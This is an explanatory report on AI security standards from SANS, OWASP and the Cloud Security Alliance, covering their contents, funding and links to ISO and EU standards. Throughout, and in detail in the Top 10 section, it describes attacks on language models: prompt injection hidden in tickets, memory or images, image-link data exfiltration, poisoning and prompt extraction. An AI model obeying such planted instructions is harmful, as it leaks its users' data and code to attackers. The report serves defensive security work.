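# Industry standards for AI security controls: SANS, OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance

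## What AI security standards are and who writes them

An AI security standard is a document from a security body that describes how AI systems fail under attack, or what an organisation should do about it. The term is used loosely, for both formal texts that national delegations vote on at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and free guides that volunteers write together and post online. Three bodies outside government have been especially active since 2023: the SANS Institute, a training company; OWASP, a non-profit for software security; and the Cloud Security Alliance, an association for cloud computing. They write mainly for organisations that build a product on a large language model (an AI system that produces text), or that buy such a product and have to judge whether it is safe to use.

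### The attacks

Prompt injection is text or other input that makes a language model act in ways its developer did not intend. A model receives the developer's instructions and all other text in one stream, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. An attacker can type a hostile instruction into the chat or use indirect prompt injection, which means hiding the instruction in a web page or email that the model will read later. Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) describe prompt injection as the most common attack on language model applications in the SANS guidelines, *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3*. They advise filtering the model's output as well as its input because they do not think anyone can catch every hostile input.

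In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with a model's training data to give the model a bias or a hidden backdoor. An attacker can also tamper with documents that the model looks up while it answers, which requires only permission to edit a file and no access to training.

An attacker can steal a model in two ways. One is to break into a server and copy the parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model. The other is to send the model many questions and train a copy on the answers, which doesn't require a break-in.

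A model leaks sensitive data when it reveals personal, financial or business information. The information may come from the training data, from documents the model retrieved, or from the developer's hidden instructions. Abugharbia and colleagues warn against relying on a model to track which user may see what. They would put the access rights in the retrieval system, so that the model receives only documents its user has the right to read.

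The newest worry is AI agents, which can call tools and take actions as well as produce text. Excessive agency means giving an agent more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. If an assistant can read email and make payments, a hostile email may cause it to make a payment, and the attacker needs no password because the assistant already has one. The OWASP AI Exchange, one of OWASP's two AI projects, summarizes the problem as "Authentication confirms identity, not intent" in its reference page *Input threats*.

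### One control in four kinds of document

A control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits a security failure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary formally defines a *security control* as a "safeguard or countermeasure" that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Other definitions that NIST collects also cover policies, procedures and organisational structures, so a rule that two people must approve a change is a control, as is encryption.

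A company that offers a language model over the internet can restrict who may query it, which shrinks the pool of possible attackers and ties each query to an account. This also makes other controls, such as rate limits, work better. The OWASP AI Exchange calculates that an attack needing 10,000 queries would take about a week at one query a minute, during which somebody may notice. Without accounts, the company can only guess who is sending each query. An attacker who opens many accounts can run the queries in parallel, so the Exchange also recommends making accounts harder to create.

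A risk list is a ranked or grouped list of what can go wrong, with suggested mitigations but no audit criteria. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is the best-known one for AI. It covers the example mostly in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry on applications that let users query a model without limit. The entry describes overload, excessive bills and theft by copying, and offers fifteen mitigations, including rate limits and quotas per user. It suggests access controls for model repositories and training environments but not for the query interface, so developers have to work out the login rule themselves.

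Guidance documents are more direct. The OWASP AI Exchange has a control called "model access control", which restricts queries to approved and identifiable users. It recommends enforcing the control at several layers, so that one failure does not expose the model, and lists exceptions, such as a model that has to stay public to serve its purpose. Abugharbia and colleagues advise, in a few sentences, against any unauthenticated or unmonitored access unless it is absolutely necessary. RAND, a US research organisation, has nearly the same control and links it to the OWASP threats it mitigates, including model theft. Security specialists call a table of such links a mapping or crosswalk. None of these texts includes a procedure for an auditor to pass or fail a company.

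The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix (AICM) is a control catalogue, a structured list of controls that an organisation can implement and be audited against. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, a public copy of the item list, includes IAM-05 on least privilege (giving each account only the access it needs), IAM-13 on uniquely identifiable users, IAM-14 on strong authentication and IAM-16 on authorisation mechanisms. The numbering lets a customer, a supplier and an auditor refer to the same requirement. The alliance also publishes documents such as the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, which give auditors procedures for assessing the evidence behind each item.

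Certification to a management-system standard covers how an organisation manages an issue, not how secure a given product is. The main such standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor would check whether the company assessed the risk of open access to its model, chose a response, made somebody responsible and reviews the result. A company that assessed the risk and recorded a decision to leave its model open could in principle still be certified. The OWASP AI Exchange similarly finds that ISO/IEC 42001 covers monitoring in full but "on a high abstraction level".

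Certification and attestation both check an organisation against one of the documents above. In a certification, an outside auditor issues a certificate that the organisation meets a standard. In an attestation, the auditor writes a report on whether the organisation's controls are well designed and whether they operate. In a self-assessment, the organisation answers a questionnaire itself. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* offers all three for AI services. At Level 1, the company fills in the AI-CAIQ, a questionnaire on the AICM. Level 2 adds an outside auditor's certificate or attestation report. For the restriction on queries, Level 1 doesn't require anyone outside the company to look at any accounts. An auditor testing that control for a Level 2 attestation report would typically draw a sample of accounts and look for the approval behind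 each.

### Who writes the standards and who pays for them

SANS sells training. It describes itself as a cooperative research and education organisation, founded in 1989, with more than 85 courses (*SANS and OWASP Join Forces to Standardize AI Security Controls*, 2025). The World Economic Forum's *Sans Institute* profile describes it as a private, for-profit US company. GIAC, which issues the professional certificates, is a SANS subsidiary (GIAC, 2026). Fees from courses and exams are thus the core of the business, but SANS gives away its AI guidelines. The guidelines have 24 named contributors, including staff of the security vendors Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and HiddenLayer, and the founder of the OWASP AI Exchange.

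OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose volunteers run more than 250 projects. Two of them, the AI Exchange and the GenAI Security Project, deal with AI, and outsiders easily confuse them. The AI Exchange is a long reference work on threats and controls, and it contributes text to formal standards. OWASP's impact report for 2025 dates it to 2022, when the engineer Rob van der Veer began writing down what he knew about securing AI systems. The GenAI Security Project grew out of the Top 10 for LLM Applications and publishes the Top 10 lists for language-model applications and for agents.

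Most of OWASP's income comes from conferences. Its unaudited *Management Report (with Dashboard)* for December 2025 shows income of $4.59 million for the year. Conferences brought in $3.41 million of that, including $2.0 million from sponsors. Donations brought in $0.89 million and individual membership fees $0.24 million. The GenAI Security Project also has its own sponsors. In September 2026 it welcomed four companies that sell security products, with F5 and WitnessAI as gold sponsors and Evoke Security and Mondoo as silver sponsors (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026).

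The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) specialises in assurance, the evidence a cloud provider gives customers that its service is secure. It publishes control catalogues, runs the STAR programme with its public registry, and sells training certificates. US tax law treats it as a business league, not a charity, as ProPublica's *Cloud Security Alliance* records. Its 2024 tax return, reproduced in Siviq's *Cloud Security Alliance*, shows revenue of $8.81 million, including $4.52 million from membership, $2.42 million from event sponsorship, $0.90 million from certification and training, and $0.83 million from platform purchases. It shows no grants. CSA's members include the kinds of cloud and AI companies that STAR assesses. In 2026 CSA launched a separate charity, the CSAI Foundation, which can take grants.

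This money is a reason to be careful with the bodies' claims about their own success. OWASP writes that through the AI Exchange it "effectively set the standard for AI security", and SANS calls itself the most trusted provider of security training. These claims may be justified, but both organizations are assessing their own work.

### Older standards

The AI documents lean on an older set of security standards, which most large companies already use in some form.

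| Standard | Publisher | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | OWASP | Risk list for web applications, now in its eighth edition (2025) |
| Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) | OWASP | Detailed requirements for building and testing a secure application; version 5.0 came out in May 2025 |
| CIS Controls | Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit | Prioritised list of defensive measures for organisations of any size |
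| NIST SP 800-53 | NIST | Large control catalogue, written for US federal information systems |
| Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM) | Cloud Security Alliance | Control catalogue for cloud services, and the parent of the AICM |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission | Management-system standard for information security; its companion ISO/IEC 27002 explains individual controls |
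| SOC 2 | American Institute of Certified Public Accountants | Attestation report on a service provider's controls |
| PCI DSS | PCI Security Standards Council, which the card companies founded | Requirements for organisations that handle payment card data |

Following a standard is voluntary unless a contract, a customer or a law requires it. Merchants have to follow PCI DSS mainly because of their contracts with banks and card companies. A software supplier may need a SOC 2 report to sign any large customer. Law and government policy require US federal agencies to apply NIST SP 800-53, while private firms can choose which parts of it to use.

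The AI standards' most likely route to legal force is the European Union's AI Act. Van der Veer co-edits prEN 18282, the draft security standard for the Act, and OWASP reports that a liaison agreement lets the Exchange donate its material directly to the drafters. If a provider follows an officially recognised standard, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Providers can prove compliance in other ways, but few are likely to want the extra work.

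### Timeline, 2023 to November 2026

- 2023: OWASP releases the first Top 10 for LLM Applications, by the account in Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.
- 17 November 2024: The 2025 edition of that list appears, a date that comes from TrustThink's *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* (2025).
- 1 July 2025: SANS and the OWASP AI Exchange announce their partnership.
- 9 July 2025: CSA releases the first version of the AICM. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) page counts 243 control objectives in 18 domains.
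- December 2025: SANS updates its guidelines to version 1.3, and OWASP publishes a separate Top 10 for agentic applications.
- May 2026: CSA sets out a plan for an annex to the AICM on catastrophic risks. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supports the work, according to Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane*.
- June 2026: CSA releases AICM version 1.1, with 247 control objectives by the count in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). On 30 June the Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1, an outside certification for AI agents, to the STAR registry.
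- 3 August 2026: The GenAI Security Project publishes the *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).
- 2 September 2026: The same project announces the donation of the Agent Control Standard, which aims at enforcing limits on agents while they run.
- November 2026: CSA is due to be midway through the annex's second phase, which develops validation protocols. The schedule in Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) has that phase running from October to December, with pilot assessments to follow in 2027.

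## The SANS guidelines, the OWASP AI Exchange and their partnership

SANS published the first version of its Critical AI Security Guidelines in March 2025. Version 1.3, from December 2025, is 18 pages long, including the cover, a glossary and a page promoting SANS courses. Earlier versions had six domains: access, data, deployment, inference (running a trained model to get an answer), monitoring and governance. Version 1.3 instead has eight categories, which SANS adopted from the OWASP AI Exchange. Most of the advice still fits under one of the older headings, so they remain a convenient way to navigate the document.

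### What the SANS guidelines contain

Abugharbia and colleagues mostly recommend ordinary security measures to control access to the model itself, because someone who can replace a deployed model can change everything the application does. They advise least privilege, encryption of stored model files and, for extra protection, trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off areas of a processor. Encryption is easy to test, because a file is either encrypted or not. They also require an application's public front end to authenticate itself to the AI system behind it. They are less firm about user logins, which they recommend "where appropriate" without specifying who decides that.

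The guidelines' advice on data is uneven. For databases that a model searches while it answers, the guidelines include least privilege for reading and writing, a secure upload path, logs of changes and checks for unauthorised edits, all of which an auditor could test. The passage on training data explains that tampering is dangerous and links to the Exchange, but it contains no controls. A separate category covers data minimisation, which means giving a model only the data it needs. It lists techniques such as synthetic training data and differential privacy (adding measured noise so that nobody can infer one person's record). The guidelines don't set an amount of noise, and two auditors could reasonably disagree about what data a model needs.

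Deployment now falls partly under supply chain management and partly under model engineering. A company has to decide whether to run a model on its own machines or use one that a provider hosts. Running it locally keeps the data in-house but takes a lot of computing power, and local models may reason less well than the leading hosted ones. For hosted models, the guidelines include questions to settle in the contract, such as whether the provider may train on the customer's data. The instruction for models from public sites is "Manually red team all imported models," which means that people should attack each model as an adversary would. An auditor could ask for a report on every imported model but would have to decide alone what counts as a sufficient test.

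Abugharbia and colleagues also recommend an AI bill of materials, a record of the datasets, models and code in a system. They warn against disclosing too much of it, since attackers can use it too. The engineering category lists training techniques for companies that build their own models, but gives no criteria for choosing among them.

SANS's advice on inference is its most specific to AI. It covers limits on what a model can do and filters on its inputs and outputs. A system that adds retrieved documents to a prompt should then filter the prompt again, because a document may contain a hostile instruction. A reviewer can check this in the system's design. The advice to avoid giving one agent several tools is as easy to check but hard to follow, because an assistant that reads email and books meetings already has two. Companies should consider rate limits, but the guidelines give no figure.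 A human should approve "high-stakes decisions", which each company has to define.

One of the document's most testable rules on monitoring is that API usage and inference should be logged by default. A later passage on incident response lists what the logs should hold: prompts, retrieved sources, outputs, function calls and tool use. An auditor could pick one conversation and check whether the logs cover all five. The advice on drift, a change in how a model behaves over time, is vaguer. It tells companies to watch for sudden changes or more refusals but sets no threshold for raising an alarm.

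On governance, Abugharbia and colleagues recommend an AI board (or a place for AI on an existing risk board), usage policies, and regular tests of models and the systems around them, though "regular" could mean weekly or yearly. They are more specific about one check, recommending that a company keep a cryptographic hash of its model files, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and verify it periodically. In the same category, under the heading "The Biggest Risk of AI Is Not Using AI", they argue that staff can easily get round a ban and that few useful business products still come without AI. Both points may well be true, but they support managing AI use and don't show that abstaining is the biggest risk.

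The SANS guidelines lack the numbered safeguards that let a company check its compliance with the CIS Controls, so a company that wants to audit itself against the guidelines has to set its own pass criteria. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security practitioners, overstated the similarity when it presented draft 1.2 of the guidelines as the AI counterpart of the CIS Controls.

### The structure of the AI Exchange

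The OWASP AI Exchange is more than twenty times as long as the SANS guidelines, and its home page gave its length as 383 pages in November 2026. Its core is a catalogue of threats, which its *AI Security Overview* sorts by the point at which the attacker gets in.

Development-time threats arise before release, when an attacker poisons the training data, steals a model from the engineers' computers, or tampers with a model from a supplier. Input threats, such as prompt injection, require only that the attacker can send input to the finished model and read its output. Runtime threats are break-ins to the running system, for instance to alter the deployed model or copy what users type.

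The same loss can come from more than one of these points. A hacker can steal training data from the database during development. Someone without that access can try membership inference, which means feeding a person's details into the finished model and studying the output for signs that the person was in the training data. Encrypting the database would help against the hacker but not against membership inference, so a company needs to know which attack it is defending against.

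The Exchange covers only threats to AI-specific assets and leaves the protection of other assets, such as an ordinary customer database, to existing guides. It refers readers to another OWASP project's Top 10 for LLM Applications for a quick overview of language-model risks.

Each threat has its own list of controls, while general controls, such as governance and human oversight, apply more widely. There are more than 50 controls. A full entry describes the control's purpose, where it applies, how to implement it and where it fails, and cites research and other standards. A large chart, the "periodic table", shows which controls belong to which threat.

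No company needs everything in the catalogue. To find out which threats apply, a reader answers questions about the system. The main ones are these:

| Question | Answer | Threats to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model generative, such as a language model? | Yes | Direct prompt injection, if an attacker can write to the model and its output could do harm; indirect prompt injection, if untrusted data enters the prompt |
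| Who trains or fine-tunes the model? | A supplier | A poisoned model from the supplier |
| Who trains or fine-tunes the model? | The company | Poisoned training data; tampering with the model during development |
| Does the system add data to the prompt, such as retrieved documents? | Yes | Manipulation or leaks of that data |
| Who runs the model? | The company | Tampering with the running model |
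| Does the model classify things, for example as spam? | Yes | Evasion |
| Is the input sensitive? | Yes | Leaks of input data |
| Does the model produce text? | Yes | Hostile code in the output |

Every system also needs protection against overuse that makes it slow or expensive.

Answering these questions is the first of ten steps. The company next estimates how likely and how harmful each threat is, and decides whether to reduce the risk, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. It records the decision, decides which risks a supplier is responsible for, and checks that the supplier deals with them. It chooses controls only at the seventh step. It then accepts the remaining risk, keeps the controls working and repeats the assessment as new threats appear.

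This order can save a lot of unnecessary work. A company whose training data is not sensitive doesn't have to stop people from extracting it. The Exchange applies the same reasoning to indirect prompt injection. If a system reads untrusted documents but has no way to send data to an attacker, a company whose only worry is leaks of confidential data can leave the risk untreated.

The hard part is finding every way data can leave the system. The Exchange explains on the same page that a manipulated model can write a link to an image on the attacker's server and put confidential data in the address. When the user's browser loads the image, it sends the data to the attacker. A team that checked only whether the system can send email would miss this route.

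The Exchange considers a system secure enough once the company can treat every risk it has identified, and accepting a risk counts as treating it. Two companies with identical systems could therefore choose different controls and both follow the method correctly. This is sensible risk management, but it leaves an outside auditor with little to test. For audits, the Exchange refers readers to OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard, a checklist with three levels.

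### From one threat to its controls

Evasion means changing an input, often very slightly, so that a model makes the wrong decision. Suppose a company installs a camera that recognises staff and opens a door for them. The model classifies images, so evasion is a threat to consider, and the company must then ask who would gain from fooling it. The Exchange contrasts a spammer, who profits from getting past a filter, with a patient who submits a photo of a skin disease and normally wants the right diagnosis. A burglar, like the spammer, would gain from fooling the model. A mistake is also more serious here than in a system that only labels pictures, because the model opens a door.

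The OWASP AI Exchange lists several controls against evasion. In adversarial training, engineers create images that fool the model, label them correctly and train the model on them. This takes a lot of extra computation and may not help against new attack methods.

Other controls work while the camera is running. A detector can look for statistical oddities in each image, or a second neural network can learn to spot manipulated ones. An attacker may still fool both the detector and the main model. A printed patch on a jacket is especially hard to catch because the camera adds its own noise to the image.

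The company can also distort every image slightly, for example by compressing it, which may destroy a carefully made pattern. Distortion makes the model less accurate on normal images, so the Exchange describes a system that classifies both the original and a distorted copy. If the results differ strongly, the system uses the result for the copy and can raise an alert. Otherwise it keeps the result for the original.

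The list also includes defensive distillation, in which engineers train a second model on the softened outputs of the first to make it less sensitive to small changes in its input. The Exchange advises care with this control and cites a 2016 paper by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, "Defensive distillation is not robust to adversarial examples", in which they broke the defence. A checklist with only the names of the controls would therefore include defensive distillation without the warning.

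None of these entries sets a pass mark. Engineers can use tools such as Foolbox to measure how easily small changes to an input fool the model, but the company has to decide what error rate to accept. It may benefit more from the general controls, which limit the damage when a model is wrong. For example, if the door also requires a badge, someone who fools the camera still can't open it without one.

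The Exchange takes the same view of prompt injection in agents. It recommends training and filtering against it, but advises designers to assume that some attacks will get through. They should rely on measures outside the model, such as minimal permissions, oversight of the agent's actions, and access rules in the surrounding software.

### What the partnership has produced

On 1 July 2025, SANS and the AI Exchange promised a single set of controls. According to the SANS Institute, the set would combine the Exchange's 200 pages with version 1.1 of the SANS guidelines, be organized under the six domains, and be open source. Rob T. Lee, SANS's chief of research, argued that defenders "do not need another framework" and should get something they could use immediately.

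Seventeen months later, the SANS guidelines and the Exchange are still separate documents. Abugharbia and colleagues describe their guidelines as aligned with the Exchange and refer readers to it for "complementary threat-focused guidance". The Exchange's licence lets anyone copy it without credit, while SANS requires credit. Volunteers edit the Exchange continuously, whereas SANS issues numbered versions. The original announcement had already invited people to edit either the SANS text or the OWASP text, in separate repositories, and asked those who chose SANS to link back to the Exchange.

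The partnership produced a common structure. In August 2025 the OWASP AI Exchange still sorted its controls into five groups and SANS used six domains, but both now use the same eight categories. Most SANS controls link to the matching page of the Exchange, which gives more detail. Some people also work on both documents. Van der Veer contributed to the SANS guidelines, and Chris Cochran of SANS leads the Exchange's work on agents.

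The Exchange claims "complete alignment" with SANS. The eight headings do align, but the controls under them match less well. The Exchange's limits on model behaviour include explainability and tests for unwanted bias, and SANS has neither. SANS also doesn't use the new headings consistently. A SANS Institute page about its wider AI security programme, the Secure AI Blueprint, still lists six categories, with model security in place of governance.

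Two linked documents may be adequate for a security team, which can start with the short one and look up details in the long one. But there is no joint list of numbered controls that the team could cite in a contract or give to an auditor, and a "single control set" would most naturally mean such a list.

SANS also promised to build the controls into its training. SANS Institute's promotional brochure, *SANS Defines the Standards*, presents the guidelines next to the Blueprint, which it ties to workforce training. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security References* page lists SEC536, a SANS course with 15 hands-on labs on attacking AI systems. The course pairs each attack with defensive controls, but the page's description of it doesn't mention the joint controls, so it is weak evidence that SANS has kept its promise.

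### A certification for people

The Exchange's list of training material also includes an AI security certification. It comes from EXIN, a certification body in Utrecht, not from SANS or OWASP. According to EXIN's *Who in your organization is qualified to secure your AI?* (2026), the AI Security Professional exam became available on 3 September 2026. The exam certifies individuals, not the security of their employers' systems.

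The exam has 40 questions, lasts 90 minutes and requires no earlier qualification. EXIN sets the pass mark at 65%, or 26 correct answers if all questions count equally. EXIN writes that the certificate "proves" that a person can recognise attacks on AI systems and govern their use. An exam of this length can show that somebody knows the material, but EXIN's announcement gives no evidence that people who pass can secure a working system.

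Van der Veer developed the courseware, so the founder of the free AI Exchange also contributed to a paid product based on it. EXIN discloses this and says that OWASP doesn't endorse any certification provider. But the certificate's full title ends in "based on the OWASP AI Exchange", which employers could easily mistake for OWASP's endorsement.

Examining people on a text that keeps changing also creates a practical problem. EXIN hosts a 321-page copy of the OWASP AI Exchange (2026) from 21 April. By November the live version was 62 pages longer, so anyone who studies from EXIN's copy misses the newest material.

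### The route into formal standards

The Exchange's best claim to influence is its work on formal standards. The committees that receive its text can accept, rewrite or drop it, so the number of pages it contributes doesn't measure how much of its text they adopt. The Exchange also describes its own role inconsistently. Its *AI Exchange Charter* gives its position as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards", while its overview page in effect calls the Exchange "the standard in AI security".

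ISO/IEC (2026) published its standard on security threats to AI systems, ISO/IEC 27090, on 14 October 2026, after about four years of work. The standard gives guidance on the threats, their consequences and ways to detect and mitigate them, but does not set requirements for certification. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), an independent commentary, describes about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection. IsecT's main criticism is that the standard deals with deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely ignores accidents, design flaws and insiders.

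The Exchange says it contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090 and claims on its home page to have "shaped" the standard. The standard gives each threat about a page, so much of the contributed text probably didn't survive in its original form, although the standard also has a clause on mitigations and three annexes. The Exchange may still have shaped the standard, since a committee can adopt a list of threats or a way of sorting them without copying the text. The Exchange's entries on adversarial training and input distortion need updating. They carry the note "Not covered yet in ISO/IEC standards", but evasion, the attack these controls defend against, is among the threats in ISO/IEC 27090.

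The companion standard, ISO/IEC 27091, will give guidance on finding and treating privacy risks throughout the life of an AI system. It is nearly finished, and ISO/IEC (2026) registered the final draft for formal approval on 13 July 2026. The Exchange lists the standard among those that use the Exchange's material but gives no page count.

The draft European standard for the AI Act, prEN 18282, could matter most to companies because of the legal presumption it may eventually carry. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) record shows that the draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, and lists it as not harmonised under the Act. The German standards body, DIN (2026), took comments until 15 July. The drafters have to work through the comments before they can produce a final text. Until then, the draft carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard, and a company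 that follows it gets no legal benefit.

CEN-CENELEC's draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The provider first identifies vulnerabilities, threats and risks, then chooses measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each type of attack. ("Control" here means limiting the consequences of an attack.) Other clauses cover testing, with acceptance criteria, and the documentation that a provider must keep. An assessor would have much more to check here than in the SANS guidelines or the Exchange. The provider can still replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another measure if it justifies the choice in writing.

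The draft devotes little space to language models. The measures against data poisoning and model poisoning take up about two pages each, while a single clause of roughly one page covers all threats related to generative AI. The draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection, but a developer of a chatbot or an agent would probably find more practical help in the Exchange. The Exchange is also free, while DIN charges at least €149.80 for the draft.

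The figures for the Exchange's contribution to this standard vary. The Exchange claimed 50 pages in August 2025 and 70 by October 2026. EXIN's *The AI Security Certification that the market will ask for* puts the contribution at "40+ pages" but says it went to the AI Act, which is a law, not a standard. The entire draft is about 55 pages, including its table of contents, definitions and annexes. Page sizes may differ, but the drafters can hardly have included 70 pages unchanged.

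Even so, the OWASP AI Exchange very likely had some influence on the standard. Van der Veer co-edits it, and the Exchange credits another contributor with reviewing it in the summer of 2026. The draft also leaves conventional security to other documents, as the Exchange does, though that idea is too common to prove a shared origin. Some text may also have come from the Exchange indirectly, since the drafters took their definition of data poisoning, with small changes, from the draft of ISO/IEC 27090, to which the Exchange had also contributed. Determining how much of the wording comes from the Exchange would require comparing the submitted text with the drafts, because the page counts do not show this.

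ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has already completed a separate standard, EN 304 223, with baseline security requirements for AI. ETSI published it on 15 January 2026 after a vote by national standards organisations, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*. The standard has 13 principles across five phases, from secure design to secure end of life, and addresses threats such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The Exchange's roadmap includes a mapping between its controls and ETSI's framework, which would help companies that use both but would not contribute to ETSI's text.

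## The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

The GenAI Security Project ranks threats in its Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications, whereas SANS and the OWASP AI Exchange describe threats without ranking them. Steve Wilson and Rock Lambros led the third edition, published in August 2026. Wilson is also chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company. In *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*, Constantin (2026) advises readers to keep both roles in mind when Wilson writes about the list.

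The new edition has 122 pages, up from 46, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by the penetration-testing firm Citadelo. The OWASP GenAI Security Project reports more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours, which suggests interest but doesn't show whether people are using the document.

The release caused some confusion about which edition was current. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a close reading in Chinese on the Taiwanese site iThome, Eric (2026) found that OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the newest on 12 August. Anyone who cites an entry by number should therefore add the year, since LLM07 was system prompt leakage in 2025 and is misinformation in 2026.

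### The ten entries

The table follows OWASP's own order. Press accounts are less reliable on the lower half of the list. For example, ReversingLabs, a software security company, puts misinformation sixth and unbounded consumption seventh.

| 2026 rank | Entry | What goes wrong | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Text or other input makes the model act in ways its developer did not intend | 1 |
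| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals personal data, trade secrets or passwords | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or software package from outside is faulty or malicious | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker tampers with the data that a model learns from or looks up | 4 |
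| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Users can trigger unlimited computation, which lets an attacker run up bills, overload the service or copy the model | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | The model produces false but credible content, and a person or program acts on it | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | An attacker extracts instructions or other text that the developer meant to hide from users | 7, as "system prompt leakage" |
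| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search system that finds documents for the model let someone read or plant text without permission | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | The application passes the model's output to a browser, database or other program without checking it | 5 |

Unbounded consumption, one of two entries that moved by more than three places, rose by four. That is more than excessive agency rose, although Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls excessive agency's climb the biggest on the list. OWASP is concerned that an attacker can trigger very expensive computation with a request that costs little to send. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations. Counting requests, as the 2025 edition recommended, won't stop that. OWASP now also recommends limits on tokens (the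 units of text that a model processes), hard spending caps, and circuit breakers that halt an agent caught in a loop.

Improper output handling fell five places, even though OWASP widened the entry to cover programs that automatically load images or links from a model's output. The AI Exchange describes the same leak in its example of an image on an attacker's server. Advait Patel, who created the OWASP tool DockSec, told ReversingLabs that the entry dropped because the ones above it had become more urgent. Since ranks are relative, the drop is no reason for a company to relax its checks on output.

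OWASP renamed system prompt leakage because the developer's instructions are only part of what an attacker can extract. The model also receives descriptions of its tools, retrieved policy documents and other text that users don't see. Developers should assume that users can discover all of it. According to an SC Media article that OWASP helped produce, they should keep passwords out of this text and never rely on it alone to stop users from doing things they aren't allowed to do.

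OWASP also arranges the ten entries in a diagram of three rings, which Eric describes in detail. The outer ring holds the ways an attacker can get in, and the centre holds the final harms. The middle ring holds four amplifiers, including excessive agency, which turn a small success into a serious one. Attacks move inwards through the rings. Defenders start at the centre by deciding which harm the company can least tolerate, instead of fixing the entries in list order.

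### Prompt injection

Practitioners have ranked prompt injection first in all three editions. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that a model can't reliably tell instructions from data, so every mitigation lowers the probability of an attack "without reaching zero".

The 2026 entry covers more attack routes than the previous one. An attacker can hide an instruction in an image, a sound file or a video. An attacker who plants an instruction in an assistant's long-term memory, or in the documents it searches, can influence every later session that reads the instruction.

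OWASP also added a lot of material on agents. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, describes one example that starts with a channel almost anyone can write to, such as a support ticket or a list of software bugs. An attacker who only has permission to file a ticket hides an instruction in one. An employee's assistant reads the ticket while logged in as the employee, follows the instruction and copies a private code repository to the attacker.

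OWASP recommends designing the rest of the application on the assumption that an attack like this will eventually succeed. The assistant in the example should have had access only to the repositories it needed, and a person should have had to approve any transfer of code out of the company. Input filters remain useful, but Citadelo reads the new edition as giving them lower priority than these limits. The AI Exchange, also an OWASP project, takes a similar view of agents.

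### Excessive agency

Citadelo explains the three causes of excessive agency using the example of an assistant that summarises email, which only needs to read messages. If the assistant's email tool can also send messages, it has excessive functionality. If it can send them from any employee's account, it has excessive permissions. If it sends them without a person's approval, it has excessive autonomy. An attacker who manipulates an assistant with all three faults can send email from any employee's account without anyone reviewing the message first.

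Each cause has its own remedy:

- Against excessive functionality, developers should remove tools that the task doesn't need and strip the others down, for instance by choosing a connector that can only read mail. They should avoid open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command.
- Against excessive permissions, the assistant should act with the access rights of the person who asked, so that it can never do more than that person could.
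- Against excessive autonomy, a person should approve actions with serious consequences, such as payments, deletions and changes to permissions.

According to Constantin, Wilson adds a policy enforcement point. This separate program sits between the model and the systems it uses, and blocks requests that break the company's rules. The separation matters because a program with fixed rules produces the same decision even when an attacker has manipulated the model.

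Since 2025, companies have moved from chatbots to agents that can act. The mitigations have changed little in that time, so the entry's rise to third place doesn't reflect a new discovery about the risk. Invicti reports that the vote and the incident records both supported the rise. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement, Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for AI agents, says the two agreed most clearly on this entry. Citadelo, however, reports that OWASP said this of sensitive information disclosure.

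Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that AI systems will need a good deal of agency to find and repair their own security flaws, and that restricting them will leave companies less secure. But OWASP objects only to agency beyond what the task requires. Its advice would let an agent that repairs code change that code, but not access the payroll system. Maccherone's argument is stronger against requiring human approval, because a person who has to approve hundreds of repairs a day will either slow the agent down or start approving repairs without reading them.

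### Misinformation

Misinformation and excessive agency can cause harm through a model's own mistakes, without an attacker. A model may invent a fact, misread an ambiguous request or repeat an error from its training data. In 2025 OWASP treated misinformation mostly as a problem of users trusting fluent text too much. The new entry also covers software that acts on the text automatically.

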